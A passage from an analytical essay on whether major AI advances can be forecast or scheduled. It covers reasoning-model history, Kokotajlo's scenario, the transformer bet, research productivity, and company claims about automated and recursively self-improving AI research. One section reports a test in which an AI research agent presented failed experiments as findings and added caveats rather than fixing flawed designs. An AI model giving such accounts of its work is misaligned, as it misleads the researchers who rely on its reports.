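Erdil also shows a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, but Ng was describing AI at the time, so these omissions weren't failed forecasts. Frey and Osborne were also partly right for the wrong reason. They expected computers to do best where people could clearly define success. Reasoning models have improved fastest on such problems, because developers can check the answers automatically.

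Instead of extrapolating, Erdil reasons from the human brain. He estimates that it performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first 30 years of life, and the largest training runs passed that figure in about 2023. Since AI still can't do everything people can, he concludes that its learning algorithms are worse. He then assumes that the total compute needed to find good enough algorithms lies somewhere between what the field has already spent, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely and the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is

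3 / (45 - 30) = 20%

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

This is one of the few recent attempts to estimate when a method will be discovered without describing the method. Like Davidson's version with compute, it assigns the same chance of success each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Both have the weakness that compute is only loosely related to how much searching has been done. A company that uses 10^26 FLOP to train one large transformer has tested one design, but it could have tested a great many small ones with the same compute.

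### Where reasoning models came from

The move to reasoning models is the best recent test of whether anyone can foresee a method, because it was a large advance and many people had written forecasts by then. The ideas behind it were published early. In November 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models would do this without further training if the prompt contained a few worked examples, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. With eight examples, the share of a set of school arithmetic problems that Google's PaLM model solved rose from 18% to 57%.

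Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a way to train a model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the researchers train it on the attempts that reach the right answer, then repeat the process. When the model fails a problem, they give it the answer and prompt it to write reasoning that leads there. A model with six billion weights trained this way did about as well on a test of common sense as one 30 times larger that had been trained to give answers directly.

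In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad team, o1 solved 74% of problems in a single attempt, while OpenAI's previous leading model solved 12%. OpenAI gave few details of the training and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

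In January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published detailed accounts of models with similar abilities within days of each other. To train an experimental version of its R1 model, DeepSeek gave an ordinary pretrained model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a required format. DeepSeek supplied no examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Moonshot used a broadly similar method for Kimi k1.5.

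The two companies' results, which came days apart, are only partly a multiple, because neither company was independent of OpenAI. The announcement of o1 had already shown that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked at scale, which would have been expensive to find out on their own. The four months between o1 and its Chinese rivals therefore mostly reflect how quickly a good laboratory can reproduce a result it knows to be possible. The two companies probably did arrive separately at one simplification: both left out two complicated techniques that many outsiders suspected were behind o1, searching through a tree of possible steps and training a second model to grade each step.

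The companies' work before September 2024 is better evidence of how much later the advance would have come without OpenAI. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on training a model to do mathematics. Researchers at Google and elsewhere were working on related ideas. Somebody else would probably have scaled up this kind of training within a year or so, though they might have spent less on it without proof that it worked.

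The date probably also depended on better pretrained models. Reinforcement learning of this kind can strengthen only reasoning that the model already produces sometimes. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 93%. If it solves the problem one time in 1,000, the chance is 1.6%, and most of the compute goes to attempts with nothing to reward. This may be why the idea published in 2022 took more than two years to become a major advance. A forecaster who had read that paper and followed how pretrained models were improving had some reason to expect the advance in the mid-2020s.

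### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had described something like it before any of those papers came out. His *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021, is an imagined history of AI for each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote what he thought was the most plausible 2022, took that as given, and did the same for each later year. He said he expected reality to diverge from this history quickly.

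The story uses "bureaucracies" to mean arrangements that feed a model's outputs back into it or into other models, so that a system can work on a problem in many stages. These are its main claims about AI, with what happened.

| Year in the story | Kokotajlo's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies adapt large models into chatbots that people pay for, though mostly for fun | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and a paid version followed in early 2023 |
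| 2023 | The excitement is intense, and revenue can repay training costs within about a year | Broadly right |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves before answering, but get distracted and it works badly | o1 made long reasoning work well that September |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Close, since xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
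| 2025 | Developers compete to make models run longer before answering, not to make them bigger | Largely right |
| 2025 | Reinforcement learning turns language models into agents, with games as the training ground | Right about reinforcement learning, wrong about games |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |
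| 2026 | Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into separate territories | Mostly wrong |

Two of the lines directly concern reasoning models. Kokotajlo expected developers to let models write at length before answering and to train the whole system by reinforcement learning, and he predicted that this would succeed in 2025. It succeeded a little earlier. He also imagined a more elaborate system than OpenAI's o1, with many trained components that pass work to one another, whereas o1 is one model that writes one long chain of reasoning. He didn't anticipate that problems with checkable answers would make the training work.

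He had predicted a general kind of method and roughly when it would appear. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explained that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can be trained to write it well, which gives a chatbot. A chatbot can be trained to reach better answers by writing a lot of text first. Several such models can then check and direct one another. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

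This reasoning partly answers Popper. Kokotajlo could describe the next method without working out the details that made it succeed, because it combined things that already existed. The same reasoning would not have helped him predict an advance that depended on an idea nobody had yet. It is also unclear how unusual his prediction was. Other people were thinking along the same lines in 2021, and Nye's scratchpad paper appeared three months after the story.

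Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded every claim Kokotajlo made about 2022 to 2024 that he could treat as a prediction. Of 35 claims, he judged 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share he judged fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. He thought the technical claims were more accurate than the ones about society, and that Kokotajlo had generally underestimated AI's abilities.

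These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. A prediction that "the hype is building" counts as much as a figure for compute. He listed the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models as one of the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The grade for the Diplomacy prediction is also debatable. Kokotajlo recalled that Cicero's results depended on its opponents not knowing they were playing a machine, since they might otherwise have tricked it.

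Scott Alexander was more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions. The US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than Kokotajlo's story predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not appear. Kokotajlo is less sure that the propaganda failed to appear, because the people who run such campaigns don't publish their results.

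In his story, Kokotajlo expected better methods and data to cut the compute needed to pretrain a large model tenfold between 2020 and 2025. The cut would have been about 180-fold at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, but 9.5-fold at the rate Patel and Han measured for newer data and training recipes. Researchers still disagree about the rate of progress over that period, so it is unclear whether he was nearly right or far too cautious.

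People remember this story because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence about forecasting in general. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021, but without a good collection of such stories, nobody can say how often one comes this close by luck. His next attempt, *AI 2027*, published with colleagues in 2025, described much faster progress and did less well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by his own organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress on the measurable quantities was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The later story was easier to get right in one way, because it began closer to the events it describes, but it includes more changes of method, including entirely new architectures.

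### A bet on the transformer

In the best-known explicit bet on a method, the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle wagered that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush bet against it. The bet was public by October 2022, when the notes to Potts (2022), a podcast episode, listed it. In that episode, Rush, who had written a widely used guide to the transformer, said he had immediately seen its value for translation but didn't think he could have foreseen its importance to the rest of machine learning.

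Questions on two forecasting sites record what people expected of the bet at different times. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), by will_aldred and elifland, combines individual forecasts. The combined forecast was 72% in October 2024, with 13 forecasters, and 90% by February 2025. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* is a play-money market.

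The Lindy rule gives a simple estimate for comparison. The transformer appeared in June 2017, about 9.6 years before the deadline, so the rule divides its age in years at the time of a forecast by 9.6 to get the probability that nothing replaces it by the deadline.

| Date of forecast | Metaculus | Manifold | Lindy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | – | – | 56% |
| October 2024 | 72% | – | 77% |
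| February 2025 | 90% | – | 80% |
| August 2025 | – | 56% | 86% |
| November 2025 | 98% | – | 88% |
| April 2026 | – | 64% | 92% |
| October 2026 | – | – | 98% |

In 2022, someone who knew only the transformer's age would have thought the bet nearly even, with a slight advantage for Frankle. That estimate probably overstated Rush's chances. For him to win, a replacement had to be invented and take the lead on most benchmarks before the deadline, and the transformer itself needed a year or more to spread from translation to other tasks. The Metaculus forecasters seem to have allowed for this as the deadline approached, since by 2025 they gave Frankle a much higher chance than the transformer's age alone would suggest.

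The Manifold price is harder to explain. Some of the difference comes from the use of play money and the small number of traders, but some may come from the ambiguity of "Transformer-like". One commenter on Manifold asked how the question would treat hybrids such as Jamba. If a hybrid led most benchmarks at the end of 2026, the two sides could reasonably disagree about who had won. Outsiders might not even know that the leading model was a hybrid, because leading companies publish so little about their designs. With less than three months left, Frankle is still very likely to win, because a hybrid with some full attention would probably count as transformer-like.

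Another trader wrote on Manifold that they had stopped betting against the transformer because they expected researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. The bet covers only one component, and the largest change in method while it was running was in how developers train models. A forecaster could have been right about the transformer every year since 2022 without predicting reasoning models.

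People are less confident about the transformer over longer periods. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* put the chance at 44% if AGI arrives before 2049. The market's definition is broad, covering any model that mainly uses attention to combine information from different positions, including simplified forms such as linear attention. Many of today's hybrids might qualify. The traders therefore thought it slightly more likely than not that the first AGI would fall outside even this broad definition.

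OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar bet with looser terms. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as betting that another architecture remains to be found that would bring as big a gain as the transformer did over LSTMs. As quoted, the bet has no deadline, so no result could prove it wrong. Frankle and Rush's bet will produce an answer, although its terms are narrow and a little ambiguous.

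### Predictions by machine

In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a language model to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. They collected pairs of methods from AI papers, described each method without its results, and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. The model, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 such pairs and able to look up earlier papers, was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a set of ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Leading models without this training did no better than chance.

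If experts can't tell which of two methods in their own field will do better, they are unlikely to pick out the next major advance from hundreds of proposals. The system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a researcher faces when deciding what to try. The test also supplies two finished ideas, so it measures how well people or systems can judge ideas rather than whether they can foresee them.

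Other systems forecast what people will work on. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* predicts which pairs of quantum computing concepts will appear together in papers, and reports 97.5% accuracy one year ahead and 95.0% five years ahead. The most useful predictor for short-term forecasts is how many neighbours two concepts share in the concept network, with more weight for neighbours that have few other links. For example, two concepts linked to the same obscure technique are more likely to appear together than two linked to "algorithm".

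These accuracies overstate the method's skill, because most pairs of concepts never become linked, and a model that predicted no link for every pair would also be right most of the time. A better measure is the chance that the model ranks a random pair that becomes linked above a random pair that doesn't. This was around 95% or higher at every horizon, and similar in robotics, advanced materials and brain implants. Even with such a ranking, most of the pairs the model flags could be wrong. For example, if one pair in 100 becomes linked, and the model flags 90% of those pairs and 10% of the others, which is roughly what such a ranking allows, only about one flagged pair in 12 would be a real link.

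The model's most useful input for five-year forecasts was whether the link already existed. Its estimates of how strong a link would become were off by about 57% at one year and 82% at five, and they worsened more quickly in fast-growing fields. AI is one of the fastest-growing fields, so forecasts of this kind would probably do worse there.

The paper acknowledges that its method forecasts precursors of breakthroughs, not breakthroughs themselves, and that no test has yet shown whether the predicted links lead to unusually influential work. An entirely new idea would be a new point in the network, but the model predicts only lines between existing points. In 2013, it could have predicted a link between two established topics in machine translation, but not the attention mechanism that Bahdanau and colleagues would later describe, because the network did not yet contain a point for it.

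In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) present a system that predicts what kind of relation holds between two things in biomedicine, for example that one gene affects another's activity. They trained it on what was known up to 1990, 2000 or 2010 and measured what share of the relations discovered in the following ten years it had predicted. Averaged over the kinds of relation, this share was only 8% lower in the last two years than in the first two, and the pattern was nearly the same for all three starting dates.

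Such a slow decline would be remarkable if the system had no knowledge of later discoveries, but it includes a language model released in 2024. Besold and colleagues gave the model only sentences published before the cut-off, and they consider it very unlikely that it drew on later knowledge, though they can't rule it out. This seems too confident for a test that starts in 1990. The model's training text probably included accounts of many discoveries from the 1990s, and partial recall of them would produce this kind of slow decline.

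Laboratory tests avoid the problem. The system produced about 1.5 million hypotheses related to ageing, biologists chose three that interested them, and an independent laboratory found evidence for two. That is encouraging, but with only three tests the true success rate could be anywhere from one in ten to nearly all, and the biologists may have picked hypotheses that were more likely than most to be true. Besold and colleagues also note that the system doesn't predict when anyone will discover a relation or how much it will matter.

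For AI itself, *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) is the closest attempt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained language models on machine-learning papers from 2024, had them write research proposals, and compared each proposal with papers from 2025. Another language model scored how closely each proposal resembled each of the ten most similar papers, and the highest of these became the proposal's score. Training raised the best model's average from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. When researchers compared the model's proposals with ones based on real papers, without knowing which were which, they preferred each kind 25 times, with ten ties.

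However, the model was told what to work on. Wang and colleagues took a research question from each 2025 paper, removed the details that would give away the solution, and supplied it with some of the earlier work the paper cited. Before the extra training, the model scored 62.6 with the question alone and 51.3 with the earlier papers alone. Much of its success therefore depended on information from the 2025 papers themselves.

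By 2016, several groups were asking how a network could translate without reading one word at a time. A model given that question might have proposed a design based on convolution or one based on attention. Under this scoring, a close match to Facebook's convolutional translator would have done as well as a close match to the transformer.

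## Can more researchers, or automated ones, bring advances on schedule?

Someone who can't say what the next major advance will be may still be able to hurry it along by paying for more research. If advances arrive in proportion to the effort people put into finding them, budgets partly set the schedule. The relationship is

rate of advances = effort × productivity

where productivity is the average number of advances that each researcher makes in a year.

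Suppose 10,000 researchers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a major advance in a given year. Together they would average 0.1 major advances a year, which gives a 39% chance of at least one in five years. Doubling the number of researchers raises the rate to 0.2 a year and the chance to 63%. But if ideas have meanwhile become twice as hard to find, each researcher's chance is only 1 in 200,000, so the rate is still 0.1 and the chance is still 39%. Without the additional researchers, the chance would have fallen to 22%.

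Productivity can fall even if ideas stay equally hard to find, because researchers duplicate one another's work. In Price's orchard, doubling the number of blindfolded pickers raises the share of apples found from 63% to 86%, so twice the effort produces only 37% more discoveries.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output, such as crop yields, by the research effort behind it, and found that it was falling in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Across the whole economy, it halved about every 13 years, according to a summary in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, research effort has to increase by about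 5.5% a year to keep growth steady.

The economy-wide figure is open to dispute because it relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain, to measure innovation. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a critique whose title says that nobody should ever use it for that purpose. But other evidence is consistent with Bloom's. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a study of 41 million articles, starts from the observation that scientific output has grown exponentially while the rate of breakthroughs has not.

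*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs in AI have both grown about threefold a year. Research inputs include people and the compute they use for experiments. On these figures, AI research has kept up its pace only because its inputs have grown so fast. In the simplest version of the paper's model, if inputs stopped growing today, efficiency would improve about 6.5-fold over the next five years instead of 243-fold.

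The number of staff at leading AI companies has roughly doubled or tripled each year, so a steady growth rate means productivity per person, by Bloom's measure, has halved every eight to twelve months. That exaggerates the fall, because many of those people were already working on AI at universities. Davidson's earlier count of papers suggested the whole field grew by only about 11% a year.

Efficiency is also a poor guide to how often major advances come, since much of the gain may be due to using one or two methods at larger scales. Scott Alexander's list of advances has gaps of seven, five and two years between deep learning in 2010 and reasoning models in 2024. The shrinking gaps are weak evidence that a growing field produces advances faster, because three random gaps would come in descending order one time in six, and people compiling such a list may include recent advances more readily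 than old ones.

Adding researchers may also achieve little without more equipment. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models AI research output as the number of researchers multiplied by the amount of compute, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. If both powers are one half, doubling the number of researchers but not the compute raises output by 41%.

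### Crowding around the winning method

Lu and colleagues think that what researchers work on matters as well as how many there are. They argue that the next breakthrough will combine ideas the current one hasn't absorbed, so a field that abandons those ideas may be losing what it needs for its next advance. To test this, they analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025.

They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each paper's abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread across keywords each year. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. It stayed flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55%, and 54% of the 918,862 moves between subfields recorded over the whole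 period were into AI.

They also treated each noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun counts once it has appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and stops counting after three years below that standard. Lu and colleagues report that the number of nouns that counted rose towards a higher ceiling after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then fell below it, more steeply the second time. They found a similar pattern in structural biology after two advances in determining protein shapes.

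The evidence for narrowing attention is fairly good, but the evidence for exhaustion is weak. Lu and colleagues fitted each period with a curve that has six adjustable numbers. The period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values, and such a curve could match almost any six values. The rising ceiling may partly reflect the growing number of papers, since a noun is more likely to appear in at least ten papers when more are published. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the data after 2022 are too thin for a definitive claim about language models.

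Nouns are also a poor measure of ideas. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words. For example, "attention" was an ordinary English noun long before Bahdanau used it for a mechanism. Popular AI adds that the study leaves out much unpublished industrial research and can't separate the effect of the transformer from the effect of the money and computing power that arrived at the same time.

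None of this shows that concentration will delay the next advance. The study doesn't measure the time between advances, and the three breakthroughs it names came about five years apart: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and large language models in 2022. Concentration might even speed up advances that, like reasoning models, build on the winning method.

The number of people working on a subject can also hold steady or grow while their share of the field shrinks. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) found that AI's share of papers in leading software-engineering venues rose from 13% in 2018 to 55% in 2025. Yet the number of papers that did not involve AI rose slightly, from 332 to 348, because the venues published twice as many papers overall. At one of the conferences, however, papers on other subjects declined by more than AI papers grew. If a field grows tenfold while the share working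 on unfashionable methods drops from 5% to 1%, twice as many people work on those methods as before. The next advance depends on whether those people can get jobs, compute and a fair hearing from reviewers, and Lu and colleagues have only indirect evidence on that. They found that reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025.

### What AI companies report about automated research

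Companies could increase research effort much faster by automating it, since copying a program takes far less time than training a scientist. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. Despite the increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of research.

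These findings are compatible. If the 26% measures researchers' time, and Claude's part of the work took no time at all, the whole would go only

1 / (1 - 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the effect inside the company, where people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, so lines of code are clearly a poor measure of research progress.

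Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. That is true, but those companies have a commercial interest in what that evidence shows.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), saying it had built an automated "research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build a more capable automated researcher by March 2028.

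Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements. One of its headline figures was 3.1 workdays of labour by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help.

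OpenAI met the date it had announced almost a year earlier, which is some evidence that companies can schedule this kind of progress. But such a flexible definition makes a deadline easier to meet, and the target was a level of ability that didn't require any particular new method.

Forecasts based on research effort also have to allow for companies choosing to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry slowdown when the company published its claim.

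### An outside test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no computer can score automatically. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each team's research question, six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU credits. The teams then reviewed the agent's papers on their own questions.

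It did all the engineering without help, but both teams rejected its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Its initial ideas were close to the teams' own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half its budget for using the model. When automated reviewers criticised its research design, it added caveats instead of changing the design.

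The teams knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model.

It could still go out of date quickly. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that AI systems could do tasks of 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. It also argues that much of an AI researcher's job breaks down into tasks of a few hours. That may be true, but Kirgis's agents failed mainly at deciding which tasks were worth doing.

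Automated systems have done better when a computer can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program and the system keeps the ones that score best. Other agents have beaten human results at training a small language model quickly, or at using a weaker model to help train a stronger one. These are improvements within known methods, so they resemble the small, frequent records in Yin and Wang's data more than an advance like the transformer.

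None of the results on that list has changed how most of the field builds its systems. But an advance from this year would not have had time to spread, and a company might keep one secret. Language-model agents have been able to do long research tasks for only a year or two, and major advances have usually come several years apart, so the lack of a major advance on the list is weak evidence about what agents can do.

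### When research speeds itself up

Automation could add a growing amount of research effort, because better AI might improve AI research, which would produce better AI. Whether this loop speeds up by itself depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate both sides. Since efficiency and research inputs have grown at the same rate, they infer that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency means that researchers need twice the effort to keep up the same pace. Doubling efficiency also makes models more capable, by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that each point has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, so the doubling multiplies research effort by

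e^(0.09 × 4.5) = 1.5

Research then needs twice as much effort, but better AI supplies only 1.5 times as much. More people and compute have to make up the difference, or progress slows. For AI to supply the whole increase, each point would have to add about 15%.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate. The table shows how the threshold changes with each estimate if the rest of their calculation stays the same.

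| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold, the figure they use | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, which covers all stages of training, would put the threshold below the estimated 9% that AI already adds, so the loop would already be speeding up by itself. The 9% is uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold increase for its Mythos Preview model.

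Two of the people who wrote the paper work at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In a note for METR (2026), they call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They are most uncertain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and ask companies to release more data about it.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a more extreme case. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in their simulation becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result means only that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. They also assume full automation, which Kirgis's agents didn't come close to achieving.

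*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that research can move quickly without such a loop if its basic productivity is high, so fast progress doesn't prove that one has started. The paper also shows that a self-amplifying period can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. That period can end when problems become hard enough.

The main difficulty for major advances is that AI may speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less with new architectures. Suppose a training run's cost is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further work on that process would save almost nothing. Automation could therefore produce rapid improvement that ends before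 researchers find a new architecture.

### The compute needed to test an idea

Automated researchers would still need computers for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of them needed almost none, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. For the rest, the compute needed per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the compute for a new innovation roughly doubled each year.

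Even so, about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model GPT-2. All the experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than twice what the final training run of its larger German translation model used. On this evidence, a shortage of compute would not have prevented many of the ideas behind today's models, including the transformer, the most important of them.

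But Barnett counts only published experiments. He leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models. This omitted work can use much more compute than the published experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. Researchers may also have used more compute than they needed because they had it, so the growth Barnett measured doesn't prove that ideas now require more.

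Small tests use little compute but can miss methods whose advantage grows with scale. If a method's efficiency gain grew with compute as the transformer's did and reached 100-fold at 10^24 FLOP, the gain would be only about 12% at 10^19 FLOP.

Suppose a company has 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments, and a convincing test takes 10^25. It can run 100 tests a year, whether its researchers propose 200 ideas or 20,000. Automated researchers would then help mainly by choosing better ideas to test. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a system to judge pairs of research ideas, which might help with that choice, though it did worse on unpublished ideas.
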